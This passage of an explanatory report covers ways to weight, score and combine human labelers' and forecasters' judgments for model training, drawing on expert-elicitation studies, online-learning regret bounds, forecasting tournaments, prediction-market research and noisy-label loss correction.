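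Combining experts' ranges by averaging their end points can give a misleading result. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of two experts whose ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts think is very unlikely to contain the answer. Averaging their probability distributions instead spreads the probability over both ranges. In a real study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, but the median of their averaged distributions was close to the true number, 200, even with equal weights.

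### The evidence against equal weighting

Cooke and colleagues pooled 49 studies from 2006 onwards, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. About three-quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting the hypothesis that an expert's probabilities are accurate. A weighting scheme could therefore correct a lot, provided that the differences between experts last.

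Experts' track records probably reflect more than luck. Cooke and colleagues shuffled each panel's answers among its members, 1,000 times per study. If the experts differed only by luck, shuffling should not have changed the scores on average. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies. The researchers estimated that perhaps a fifth of the panels had no lasting differences between experts to exploit.

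Testing weights on the same questions used to set them makes the weights look better than they are. Colson and Cooke therefore calculated weights from 80% of each study's seed questions, tested them on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 when Cooke and colleagues extended the test. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would win in at least 26 of 33 studies about one time in a thousand.

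The improvement came from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Both are near the 0.5 that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average, although two or three held-out questions are too few to detect much miscalibration. Performance weights scored better overall because the researchers judged both methods by calibration times information, which the classical model is designed to maximise.

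The gain also depended on whether at least one expert was good. In studies where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, performance weights scored 2.1 times as high as equal weights on average, compared with 1.2 times in the other studies. A developer whose labelers are all poor may therefore gain little from weighting them by performance.

Weighting may also matter less than how the analyst asks the question. Cooke and colleagues compared each method's middle value with the truth. Averaging the experts' middle values gave errors that were typically 1.46 times as large as those from averaging their distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as those from averaging them with performance weights. Most of the improvement came from asking for ranges and averaging the resulting distributions, and performance weights reduced the remaining error by only about 11%. Even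 that figure is probably too high, because the same seed questions were used to set the weights and to test them.

Some earlier tests by other researchers were less favourable. Robert Clemen found that performance weights won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck, and Lin and Cheng found no significant advantage across 40 studies. Both left out one seed question at a time and predicted it using weights based on the rest. Colson and Cooke object, fairly, that this method is biased against weighting. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight. If one tail is left out, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, so the weighted forecast gives the missing toss a 68% chance of being heads. Leaving out a head has the opposite effect. Cooke invented the model and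 co-wrote the evaluations of 33 and 49 studies, but he was not involved in a 2014 evaluation by Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani, which tested every possible split of the seed questions in 62 studies. Colson and Cooke set aside those that overlapped with their own or were parts of a larger study, and performance weights won in 31 of the remaining 40. McAndrew and colleagues concluded from the wider literature that sophisticated weights usually improve only slightly on equal ones.

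The weights can also be very unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights after leaving out three questions at a time. Eight experts received some weight in at least one version, and seven of those eight had no weight in some versions and all of it in others. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, found that across 6,761 forecasts, differences between questions accounted for more of the variation in scores than differences between experts. This is another reason to give all labelers the same questions, since a labeler who happened to get easy questions would look skilled.

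This evidence doesn't cover two-way comparisons, which is its biggest gap for a developer who trains models on them. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, point out that the results favouring performance weights all come from questions about numerical quantities, and that measuring performance on event probabilities takes many more seed questions. Ten questions with three values each may be enough to expose an expert whose ranges are far too narrow, but ten questions can't distinguish a labeler who is right 45% of the time from one who is right 55% of the time.

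### Updating weights as outcomes arrive

A developer who can't run a long test can start with equal weights and adjust them as outcomes come in. In the standard method, called multiplicative weights, each labeler starts with a weight of 1. For each question, the developer picks a labeler at random, with probability proportional to weight, and follows that labeler's answer. When the outcome is known, the developer multiplies the weight of every labeler who was wrong by e^(−η), where η sets how fast the weights change.

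The developer can't know in advance who will turn out to be best, but can limit the cost of not knowing. Suppose there are N labelers and T questions, the best labeler makes B errors, and the developer expects to make L. The total weight starts at N and can't end below the best labeler's own weight, e^(−ηB). On each question the total shrinks in proportion to the share of weight on the wrong answer, which is also the developer's chance of error. It can be shown that after T questions the total is at most N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8). Combining the two limits and taking logarithms gives:

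L − B ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals √(T ln N / 2). Researchers call L − B the regret. With 100 labelers and 1,000 questions, η is about 0.19, so each error reduces a labeler's weight by about 17%, and the regret is at most about 48 errors. This bound doesn't require labelers to be independent or consistently skilled, and it holds even if an opponent chooses the outcomes to make the regret as large as possible.

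How much 48 errors matter depends on the field. If the best labeler is right 90% of the time, the developer is right at least 85% of the time. If the best is right 55% of the time, as a good stock picker might be, the developer is guaranteed only 50.2%. With 10,000 questions, the guarantee rises to about 53.5%. Adding labelers weakens the guarantee only slightly, because the bound depends on the logarithm of their number. Having 10,000 labelers would raise it from 48 errors to 68.

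If every labeler is worse than the baseline, the method steers the developer towards the least bad one. The developer can fix this by entering the baseline as an extra labeler, for example one that always answers "beat" or follows the market price. With 101 entrants, the bound is still about 48 over 1,000 questions, so the developer's expected accuracy is at most about 4.8 percentage points below the baseline's.

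Asking for probabilities gives a much better guarantee. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, cite a result by Kivinen and Warmuth that if developers take a weighted average of the labelers' probabilities and score them by squared error, the regret has a limit that doesn't grow with the number of questions. In its standard form the limit is 2 ln N, where N is the number of labelers. With 100 labelers, the developer's total Brier score is therefore at most 9.2 worse than the best labeler's, or about 0.009 per question over 1,000 questions.

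### How reputation weights tempt labelers to misreport

Labelers may care about their weight, especially if it affects their pay, their status or whether the developer renews their contract. Then even a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee honesty, because they care about their share of the total weight, which also depends on how badly everyone else does.

Freeman and colleagues prove this with an example in which one labeler thinks an event has a 50% chance and all the others say 0%. Suppose there are 99 others and the developer reduces weights according to the Brier score, with η at 0.19. If the event happens, the others each lose about 17% of their weight, so any weight she keeps is a larger share of the total. If it doesn't happen, they lose nothing. Her score therefore matters more to her if the event happens, and she does best by saying about 55%. *On the price of exact truthfulness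 in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) likewise traces the problem to the step that converts weights into shares of the total.

Freeman and colleagues restore honesty by treating weight as money in a betting pool. After each question, a labeler's share π changes to:

π × (1 − η × (her Brier score − the group's weighted average Brier score))

The labelers' shares always add up to 1, so the developer doesn't have to rescale them. A labeler's new share falls linearly as her Brier score rises, so her expected share is largest when she reports what she believes, because that minimizes her expected Brier score.

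The guarantee is looser, with regret of at most 2√(T ln N), or about 136 for 100 labelers and 1,000 questions. In practice the loss in performance may be small. Freeman and colleagues tested the rule on forecasts of American football games from FiveThirtyEight's contest, using groups drawn from the 302 people who predicted all 267 games of the 2018–19 season. The rule did almost exactly as well as the most similar ordinary method, though worse than the version of multiplicative weights designed for squared error. The methods received the same forecasts, so the test measured how much performance the honest rule loses, but not how much a developer gains when labelers stop misreporting.

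Keeping labelers honest weakens the guarantee more when the developer can ask only one labeler per question. Freeman and colleagues' rule for that case has a regret bound of about 3,900 for 100 labelers and 1,000 questions, which guarantees nothing because the bound exceeds the number of questions. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) reports that no choice of settings can bring the rule's worst-case regret down to the usual rate. On the football data, however, the rule did only slightly worse than the standard method.

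These rules also assume that labelers care only about their weight on the next question. Someone who plans further ahead can gain by misreporting, though Freeman and colleagues found negligible gains in their examples. They also tried a lottery-based rule that gives even these people no reason to misreport, but it did noticeably worse when there were many forecasters. A developer who employs the labelers can more simply keep the weights private and base pay and renewals on each person's own Brier score.

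## What forecasting tournaments and markets show about good judges

Weighting labelers by their records helps only if people who were accurate on past questions stay accurate on new ones. Most of the evidence comes from political forecasting, where questions have clear answers within months. Newer evidence comes from betting markets, where people bet money on their forecasts and lose it to better-informed bettors.

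### Political experts against chance and simple rules

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts and published the results in 2005. The experts gave probabilities for events such as wars between states, the break-up of multi-ethnic countries and growth in emerging markets. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. It also reports that those who most disliked open questions were especially likely to exaggerate how far they beat chance on long-range forecasts in their own field.

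People often cite the study as proof that experts can't beat random guessing, but failing to beat chance isn't the same as being reliably wrong. Nothing in these findings suggests that a developer could do well by reversing a political expert's answers. The comparison with simple models is more damaging to the case for using experts, because a developer could use such a model instead.

The study also wasn't designed to show how good experts can be. Tetlock had to promise them anonymity, and there was no contest with public winners and losers. His results therefore describe people with little reason to try hard, and a labeler hired for having a doctorate and paid by the hour may have just as little.

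### How the Good Judgment Project won

In 2011 IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, began a tournament to get the best possible forecasts instead of typical ones. Five research programs recruited their own forecasters and competed for the lowest Brier score on more than 200 questions, on subjects from oil prices to changes of leadership in Zimbabwe. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Mellers worked on, won. Its best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts.

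That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because questions like these often ask whether something dramatic will happen, and it usually doesn't. On a similar forecasting site in the same period, only 18% of the events happened, so answering "no" every time would have been right 82% of the time. The comparison with other forecasters is better evidence. The project beat the simple average of a control group, whose members worked alone and without training, by 60%, and beat the other teams by 40%. Tetlock and colleagues attribute its success to four things:

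| Change | Approximate gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting and keeping better forecasters | 10% | Forecasters in rival programs |
| Training people to avoid common biases | 10% | No training |
| Working in teams or a prediction market | 10% | Working alone |
| Better statistical aggregation | 35% | A simple average |

The project randomly assigned people to training and to teams, so those gains probably came from the training and the teams rather than from differences between the people. Recruitment wasn't random.

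The largest gain came from arithmetic done after the forecasters had finished. If several people hold different pieces of evidence and each says 70%, all the evidence together usually justifies more than 70%. The project's algorithm therefore moved the group's forecast away from 50%, which is called extremizing. A simple version averages the log-odds of the forecasts and multiplies by a constant:

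ln(P / (1 − P)) = a × average of ln(p / (1 − p))

With a = 2, a group whose members all say 70% gets a combined forecast of 84%. Extremizing helps when a group leans the right way but is underconfident, but it is dangerous when the members share a mistake. If everyone is like Carla, who says 70% about events that happen 40% of the time, it worsens the group's Brier score from 0.33 to 0.44. So a developer should estimate the constant from resolved questions in the same field rather than copy it from a political tournament.

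### How much of a ranking is luck

Each year the project moved its top 2% of forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. Some of the experts it consulted expected this to fail, because people at the top of a ranking usually got there partly by luck, which doesn't last.

The size of this effect depends on how many questions the ranking covers. Suppose labelers' true accuracies average 50% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and each answers 100 test questions. The top 2% will be right about 67% of the time on the test but about 59% afterwards, because half of their lead was luck. If the test has 1,000 questions, the top 2% will score about 63% on it and about 62% afterwards. These figures assume independent questions, so they are optimistic for stock picks.

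Superforecasters didn't fall back toward the average at all from one year to the next. In the tournament's second year, the averaged forecasts of five teams of 12 beat the targets that IARPA had set for the fourth year. This is strong evidence of lasting skill, but it probably overstates how much of their initial lead came from skill. Joining an elite team gave them both better colleagues and a flattering title, and either could have made up for fading luck. Tetlock and colleagues accept that this is unresolved, and planned experiments on how superforecasters would have done without the label.

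IARPA's next tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, shows more clearly how quickly skill can be identified. In 2018 one of its research groups, SAGE, had 326 volunteers who each made at least five forecasts, across 188 questions. Researchers predicted the volunteers' accuracy on later questions from their earlier results, activity, test scores and demographics. Before any question had resolved, the researchers had to rely on measures such as reasoning tests and education. Once 20 had resolved, past performance was the better predictor. After 80, a model combining all the predictors explained 57% of the lasting differences in accuracy between people.

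Reaching that 57% required a scoring method that adjusted for how early each person forecast, since questions get easier as the deadline approaches. A simpler method, which compared people on the same questions but ignored timing, explained 34%. In 2019 the researchers repeated the exercise with 547 paid online workers. The best method explained only 35% of the differences after 80 questions and 53% after 200.

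Among the volunteers, the number of forecasts a person made, including revisions, was a better sign of a good forecaster than accuracy until about 40 questions had resolved. This wasn't true of the paid workers, who had to make at least five forecasts in each weekly session. A developer who sets quotas probably loses this early sign.

Eighty questions would be far too few to show that a stock picker who is right 45% of the time does worse than chance. They were enough to be useful here partly because forecasters gave probabilities, and probably also because volunteers differ far more in effort and knowledge than professional investors do. Weighting people by estimated skill modestly improved the combined forecasts in both seasons, but the elaborate measures of skill did little better than simple ones.

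### Scoring people by what they add to the group

Good forecasters may add little to a group if they all know the same things. In *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*, Budescu and Chen therefore proposed scoring each person by how much worse the group's forecast becomes without them.

In their example, nine judges put an event at 20%. If it happens, the group's Brier score is 0.64. Adding a tenth judge who says 70% raises the average to 25% and improves the score to 0.56, so the tenth judge's contribution is about 0.08. A 70% forecast for an event that happened is unremarkable by itself, but this one moved the group when it was wrong. The contribution-weighted model averages each judge's contributions over many events, drops judges whose average is negative, and weights the rest by their averages.

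Budescu and Chen tested the model on a public website where 1,233 volunteers forecast 104 events in politics, business and other fields. They used the 420 people who had answered at least ten questions, of whom about 220 had positive contributions. For each event, they calculated the weights from all the other events. Converted into Brier scores, the results were:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
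| Simple average of all 420 | 0.163 |
| All 420, weighted by past scores | 0.227 |
| About 220 with the best past scores, weighted by those scores | 0.199 |
| Positive contributors, equal weights | 0.135 |
| Positive contributors, weighted by contribution | 0.117 |

About 60% of the improvement over the simple average came from choosing which forecasters to drop. The published version, *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, extended the test to almost 200 events and found the same pattern in economic forecasts from the European Central Bank.

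But the simple average is a weak baseline. Only 18% of the 104 events happened, and someone who forecast 18% every time would have scored 0.148, better than the average forecast of the 420 people. Nobody knew the exact rate beforehand, but any fixed forecast from about 6% to 30% would have done at least as well as the crowd. The contribution-weighted model also beat the constant 18% forecast, though by a smaller margin than it beat the crowd.

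The poor results from weighting by past scores are surprising, since similar weights helped in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. One likely reason is that the volunteers chose their own questions and answered only 23 of the 104 on average, so they could have scored well by picking easy ones. In the later competition, researchers compared people with others who had answered the same questions. Contribution corrects for this in a similar way, by measuring each person against the group on every event.

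Budescu and Chen then used the model on 90 new events, updating the weights as outcomes arrived. Its Brier score was 0.121, better than the 0.164 from a simple average. The improvement came mainly from military and political questions. The model made almost no difference on 19 business questions, and on 16 economic questions it worsened the score from 0.163 to 0.214. These samples are small, but the business and economic questions are the closest to those a trader would answer.

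A test on American football was also discouraging. When Budescu and Chen applied the model to 93 fans' predictions of games in the 2007 season, it did about 2% worse than a simple average. It worked well only after they replaced a third of the fans with simulated experts, whose errors they had capped using the actual results. The model had identified all the simulated experts by the third week, so it can find skilled people quickly when they stand out, but the group must already contain some skill.

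Contribution is also a poor basis for pay, because it can reward exaggeration. If the nine judges from the earlier example say 20% and a tenth believes the probability is 30%, she maximises her expected contribution by bringing the group's average as close to 30% as she can. Even answering 100% brings the average only to 28%, so that is her best answer. Budescu and Chen's volunteers received points for accuracy and participation, so they had no such reason to exaggerate. A developer can use contribution to set weights, but should keep paying people based on their own Brier scores.

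### Small elite groups or the whole crowd

If most of the gain comes from dropping people, a developer might keep only a handful. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov and colleagues (2024) compared large crowds with small elite ones over several years of a forecasting competition. Some forecasters traded in a prediction market, and others stated probabilities in teams. The small elite crowds beat the larger ones under both systems, and the two systems were statistically tied. They also expect a market's top earners to keep doing well if moved to an elite polling team.

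The tie is convenient for a developer, who can collect probabilities directly without running a market. It surprised people who expected markets to win. In Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, Tetlock says that in theory markets should always do better, because they are the most efficient way to combine what a crowd knows.

In an analysis of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, by contrast, the combined forecast of the whole community usually beat that of the best few forecasters. The two results may be compatible, because superforecasters worked together in teams, whereas the best few on Metaculus were a subset of the people already in the community forecast. People who keep forecasting on a site like Metaculus for no pay are also probably better than typical recruits, so removing the rest of the community loses more information. A developer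 can test which works better for a given group by choosing the best few on one set of questions and comparing them with everyone on another set.

### Skilled traders on Polymarket

In prediction markets, unlike political tournaments, opponents profit from a forecaster's mistakes. Gomez-Cram and his colleagues studied every trade on Polymarket from 2023 to 2025, a total of $13.76 billion across 1.72 million accounts.

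In *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, Nechepurenko (2026) separated skill from luck by comparing each account's actual profit with its profits in 10,000 simulations. Each simulation kept the account's events, prices, bet sizes and timing, but randomly set whether it had bought or sold in each event. All of an account's trades within one event switched direction together, because related bets tend to win or lose together. An account counted as skilled if fewer than 5% of the simulations matched or beat its actual profit, and as unskilled if more than 95% beat it.

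| Group | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Skilled winners | 3.1% |
| Lucky winners | 29.0% |
| Unlucky losers | 61.4% |
| Unskilled losers | 6.4% |
| Market makers | 0.1% |

Up to 5% of people who only guess can pass a test with a 5% cut-off, so the 3.1% isn't evidence of skill by itself. The better evidence is that when the events were split at random into two sets, 44% of the accounts classed as skilled on one set were also classed as skilled on the other, far more than luck would produce. Nechepurenko gives the corresponding figure for mutual fund managers as roughly 10%.

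Profit alone is a poor way to find these people, because lucky winners outnumbered skilled ones by about nine to one and took 69% of all gains. Skilled traders and market makers together took a little over 30%. The unskilled losers are a large group who picked sides worse than a coin toss would have in this period, though some were surely just unlucky.

Splitting events at random also can't show whether skill lasts, because both sets come from the same years. A trader who found a profitable trick in 2024 would look skilled on both, even if rivals had copied it by 2025. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) found only modest persistence in performance from month to month across 588 million Polymarket trades. They warn that even this may reflect which accounts remain in the sample rather than skill. Their result is more relevant to a developer,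 who wants to know how labelers will do next year.

The skilled traders may also have had inside information, and the test can't rule this out. As Nechepurenko points out, it would give the same result for someone who is good at pricing basketball bets and someone who trades on classified intelligence. In April 2026 US prosecutors charged an army master sergeant with using classified information to make about $410,000 on Polymarket. The researchers separately flagged 1,950 accounts as suspected insiders, mostly because they were new, bet on one event and then went quiet. But the skill test leaves out insiders of this kind, because it covers only accounts that traded in at least ten events. Nobody has reported how many of the flags are correct.

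*Prediction Market Accuracy* (2026), IAQF's abstract for a September talk, rejects insider trading as the explanation for accurate prices, because insiders have an advantage on only a few events while skilled traders do well across many. Akey and colleagues also think insider trading is unlikely to explain the largest winners' success. The distinction between skill and inside information matters for training because an insider's record doesn't show how well that person would label other questions, and a model can't learn to reproduce an insider's access to leaked information.

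Honest skill at trading may not make someone a good labeler either, because speed and skilful use of orders make money in a market but don't improve answers to a questionnaire. According to the abstract, skilled traders react to public news as it arrives, bet against the crowd's mistakes and remove inconsistencies between prices. For example, if two contracts that together must pay $1 cost 97 cents in total, a trader can buy both and make 3 cents without any opinion about the event. Akey and colleagues found that successful traders tend to post limit orders, while unsuccessful ones accept the prices on offer. The pattern was the reverse among Finland's individual investors, whose limit orders lost money to better-informed traders.

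### Who pays the informed minority

Gomez-Cram presents these results as a challenge to the wisdom of crowds, since an informed minority makes prices accurate. But that minority depends on the crowd, because people do research and correct prices when they expect to profit. Those profits come from everyone else's losses, as the researchers acknowledge in their abstract.

Several studies of other markets support this objection. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, analyzed 41.6 million trades on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, and found that traders shared a consistent bias toward betting too much on "yes" in markets that mostly resolved "no". Their losses more than covered what market makers lost to better-informed traders. *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (Roosevelt Institute, 2026) gives an idea of the amounts involved.

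In *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds*, Brown and Yang use the annual Queen's Club tennis tournament as a natural experiment, because every other year it clashes with a major football tournament that draws casual bettors away. In those years, tennis betting prices were significantly less informative. A developer who invited only the skilled 3% to a private market might find that they had little reason to trade with each other.

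Developers can avoid this by paying for accuracy themselves, either through a market scoring rule or by paying judges according to their Brier scores. Good judges can then earn money even if bad judges don't lose any. In the Good Judgment Project, the forecasters in polls were as accurate as the markets, without taking money from other forecasters.

### Unrepresentative traders and accurate prices

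Developers often try to recruit labelers who represent the wider population. There are good reasons to do this for questions about values, but *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) suggests that it matters much less for questions of fact. The study analysed data that Kalshi supplied on trades from the month before the 2024 US election. The traders were 86% male, and half were under 30. Critics had argued that such a group would favour Donald Trump and bias the prices.

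The traders' politics seem to have leaned the other way, since Kalshi's volume came from areas where only 28% voted Republican. People who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris and had the lowest returns, while those who made more than 5,000 trades put 64% on Trump and had the highest. Among people who made more than 100 trades, who accounted for 93% of the volume, the politics of their home area had no relation to which candidate they bet on.

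Kalshi and three other large betting markets had Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185 for the national race, while three forecasts based on polls scored between 0.241 and 0.252. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because there was only one national result. Giving Trump a 58% chance every day would have scored about 0.18, and giving him 50% would have scored 0.25. Kalshi also beat the polls in all seven battleground states, but Trump won all seven, so they hardly count as separate tests. Kalshi's better scores in 19 Senate races are more persuasive.

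The exception was a set of 24 contracts on House districts, which opened six days before the election and attracted less than $250,000 in total. Kalshi scored 0.241 on these, worse than a poll-based model's 0.192. In the national race, PredictIt, which limited each trader to $850 per contract, did worse than the other markets. Crane and Strumpf argue that prices are accurate when people who trade for profit can bet enough to outweigh those who trade on their preferences. Both cases fit this explanation, though they don't prove it.

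In a market, people who stake more have more influence, whereas labelers on a panel usually have equal votes. Kalshi's single-trade users had almost no effect on its prices, but people like them could dominate an equal-vote panel. To limit the influence of poor judges as a market does, a developer has to test labelers and weight their votes accordingly.

### AI forecasters

The best labeler for a forecasting question may now be a model. Metaculus compares automated forecasters with professional ones in its FutureEval series. Professionals led in the early rounds, but models improve quickly, so a developer should check the latest round before choosing between them.

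A developer can measure a model's accuracy on thousands of individual questions for less than a person would charge to answer a few dozen. But the model may have seen the outcomes of old questions in its training data, so the test has to use events that haven't happened yet. Extra forecasts about the same few quarters of stock returns also add little information about its accuracy. Models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, in which case averaging ten models' forecasts would help less than averaging ten people's.

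Even a model that matches professional forecasters may not beat a market price. If many traders use the same models, prices will soon reflect the models' forecasts. A developer should therefore test AI and human labelers against the same baseline.

### What carries over to fields where opponents adapt

Traders face rivals who adapt to them, but a superforecaster who gets better at predicting elections in Zimbabwe doesn't make the next one harder to predict. Political tournaments also compare forecasters with each other or with a simple average, not with a market price. A forecaster with a Brier score of 0.15 has done well compared with a coin toss, but if the market scored 0.14 on the same questions, trading on that forecaster's disagreements with the price would probably lose money.

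The evidence from competitive fields is correspondingly weaker. The contribution-weighted model failed on economic questions and football games, and the M6 competition's investment results could have been pure luck. Polymarket is the main exception, and skill may be easier to see there because so many traders are amateurs. Professional stock markets have far fewer easy opponents, so a developer who recruits stock pickers should expect persistence closer to the fund managers' 10% than to Polymarket's 44%.

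The tournaments' methods carry over to other fields better than their results do. Clear questions, stated probabilities and scores against outcomes are useful in any field. In a competitive field, a developer should make the test stricter by choosing labelers on their scores from one period and checking them in a later one, with the market price as the baseline. In some fields, no labelers will pass, and the market price is then a better training label than any of their opinions.

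## When to discard a bad judge's answers and when to reverse them

A developer whose labelers all fail the test may still be able to use their answers. On a yes-or-no question, a labeler who is reliably right 40% of the time is as informative as one who is right 60% of the time, because reversing her answers makes them right 60% of the time. If 25 independent labelers are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 15% of the time. A developer who reverses the majority's answer will therefore be right 85% of the time, compared with 50% for one who discards all 25 answers and guesses.

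The arithmetic is sound, but a developer only knows that a labeler was right on 40% of past questions. Reversing her next answer assumes that she will still be wrong more often than right.

### Stock tips that lose money

The strongest evidence that many people are persistently wrong comes from social media. In *Finfluencers*, Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues (2024) studied 72 million posts by more than 29,000 people who shared investment ideas on StockTwits. They measured the risk-adjusted return from following each person's advice, then fitted a statistical model to separate skill from luck. They estimated that 28% of these people had skill, 17% had none, and 55% had negative skill. Following the advice of that last group lost 2.3% a month.

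These people tended to chase rising stocks and share the crowd's enthusiasm, and their posting peaked around the time prices did. Such habits give a developer some reason to expect the error to continue. Kakhbod and colleagues also found that skill persisted, but they compared first-year results with those from the whole sample, which includes that year. Comparing two separate periods would have been a stricter test. The 55% also depends on the model's assumptions about how luck and skill vary.

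A developer also can't assume that every online stock tipster's advice is worth reversing. Kakhbod and colleagues cite a study of Seeking Alpha, a site that selects its contributors, in which 56% of authors predicted returns correctly.

### What has to be true before reversal helps

**The record has to be long enough.** The table below estimates how often a labeler's reversed answers will be right, using shrinkage as for labeler weights. The middle column starts from an imaginary record of 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones. The last column starts from 55 right and 45 wrong, which suits a field where most labelers are slightly better than chance.

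| Labeler's record | Reversed accuracy, prior of 50% | Reversed accuracy, prior of 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 | 51.7% | 47.5% |
| 80 of 200 | 56.7% | 55.0% |
| 400 of 1,000 | 59.1% | 58.6% |

After 20 questions, whether to discard or reverse a judge's answers depends on what the developer believed beforehand. Testing many people also makes it likely that some will score badly by chance. If 100 labelers guess at random on 100 questions, about three will get 40 or fewer right, and reversing their answers gains nothing.

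Reversing a bad judge's answers works only if her error lasts. Suppose a judge who expects trends to continue is right 40% of the time in markets where prices reverse and 60% of the time in markets where they don't. Reversing her answers beats a coin toss only if reversing markets make up more than half of the period in which the developer uses her answers. A developer who tested her during a year of reversals could easily overestimate that share.

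**Reversing a judge's answers can help only in cases where the error is present.** Fund managers' sales usually did worse than random ones, but their sales on earnings-announcement days seem to have done better. A developer who reversed every sale would probably make the earnings-day sales worse.

**The error must not depend on who sees the answers.** If stock analysts publish low earnings forecasts to please company managers, they may give higher ones when a developer pays them for private forecasts. A correction learned from the published forecasts would then push the private ones too high.

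### Wrong most of the time but pointing the right way

Even a stable accuracy below 50% doesn't always justify reversal. Suppose a stock rises in 20% of weeks, and a labeler says "up" before 90% of the rises but also before 70% of the falls. She is right only 42% of the time because she says "up" far too often, but a rise is still more likely after she says "up" (24%) than after she says "down" (8%).

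Reversing the judge's answers would raise her accuracy to 58%, but always saying "down" would be right 80% of the time. The developer should instead treat her "up" as a 24% chance of up and her "down" as an 8% chance of up.

A developer can check whether a labeler's answers are negatively correlated with the truth by adding her error rate when the share rises to her error rate when it falls. The correlation is negative only if the total exceeds 100%. Here the rates are 10% and 70%, which add up to 80%, so her answers are still positively correlated with the truth.

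### Correcting the training loss

The same two error rates appear in a method for training directly on unreliable labels. Training a model usually means reducing its loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the labels. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to adjust the loss so that, on average, it equals the loss the model would have had with the true labels:

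corrected loss = [(1 − e(opposite)) × loss(given) − e(given) × loss(opposite)] / (1 − e(given) − e(opposite))

Here "given" is the label the labeler chose and "opposite" is the other one. Her error rate is e(given) when the given label is true and e(opposite) when the opposite label is true.

If she is wrong 60% of the time in both cases, the corrected loss is:

(0.4 × loss(given) − 0.6 × loss(opposite)) / (−0.2) = −2 × loss(given) + 3 × loss(opposite)

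The signs reverse her labels by making training push the model towards the opposite of each one. Suppose the original loss is 0 when the model agrees with a label and 1 when it disagrees. The new loss is then 3 when the model agrees with her and −2 when it disagrees. A model that is always right agrees with her 40% of the time, so its average loss is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0. A model that is always wrong agrees with her 60% of the time, so its average loss is 1. The original loss would give the same averages with true labels.

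But the loss on a single label now varies between −2 and 3 instead of 0 and 1, so the developer needs many more labels. The last column below shows how many corrected labels give as much information as one outcome label for measuring the accuracy of a model that is right half the time.

| Labels that are wrong | Multiplier on loss(given) | Multiplier on loss(opposite) | Labels needed to match one outcome |
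|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.75 | −0.75 | 6 |
| 40% | 3 | −2 | 25 |
| 45% | 5.5 | −4.5 | 100 |
| 50% | undefined | undefined | no number is enough |
| 55% | −4.5 | 5.5 | 100 |
| 60% | −2 | 3 | 25 |
| 70% | −0.75 | 1.75 | 6 |

The rows for 40% and 60% mirror each other, which restates the original argument for reversal. Near 50%, the method fails because the number of labels needed grows without limit and a small mistake about the error rate can reverse the training. If a developer thinks 52% of the labels are wrong when the true figure is 48%, the corrected loss equals, on average, the loss on the wrong answer. Distinguishing 48% from 50% takes about 4,900 questions.

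Natarajan and colleagues assumed that the two error rates add up to less than 1, which excludes labelers whose answers are negatively correlated with the truth, although their algebra works for any total except 1. On an artificial dataset, their methods reached over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted. They chose the error rates by trying several values and keeping the ones that worked best. This can't distinguish labelers who are wrong 40% of the time from labelers who are wrong 60% of the time, because swapping the true answers turns one case into the other without changing the data. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the need to know the error rates the bottleneck in applying such methods. A developer who suspects a negative correlation has to measure the rates against outcomes.

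### Adding an inverted copy of every labeler

When outcomes keep arriving, a developer doesn't have to decide in advance which labelers to reverse. The developer can use multiplicative weights, which reduce a labeler's influence after each error, and enter every labeler twice, once with her own answers and once with those answers reversed. *The Many Faces of Exponential Weights in Online Learning* (van der Hoeven, van Erven and Kotłowski, 2018) describes an established algorithm that does this by starting with equal weight on each input and its negation.

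Doubling the pool from 100 to 200 entrants raises the bound on excess errors over 1,000 questions only slightly, from about 48 to about 51.

In return, the method protects the developer when the labelers as a group are wrong more often than right. If all 100 labelers are right 40% of the time, the ordinary method guarantees only about 35% accuracy. With inverted copies in the pool, the best member is right about 60% of the time, and the guarantee rises to about 55%. A labeler who is right half the time and her inverted copy roughly cancel each other out, so the method also discards people who know nothing.

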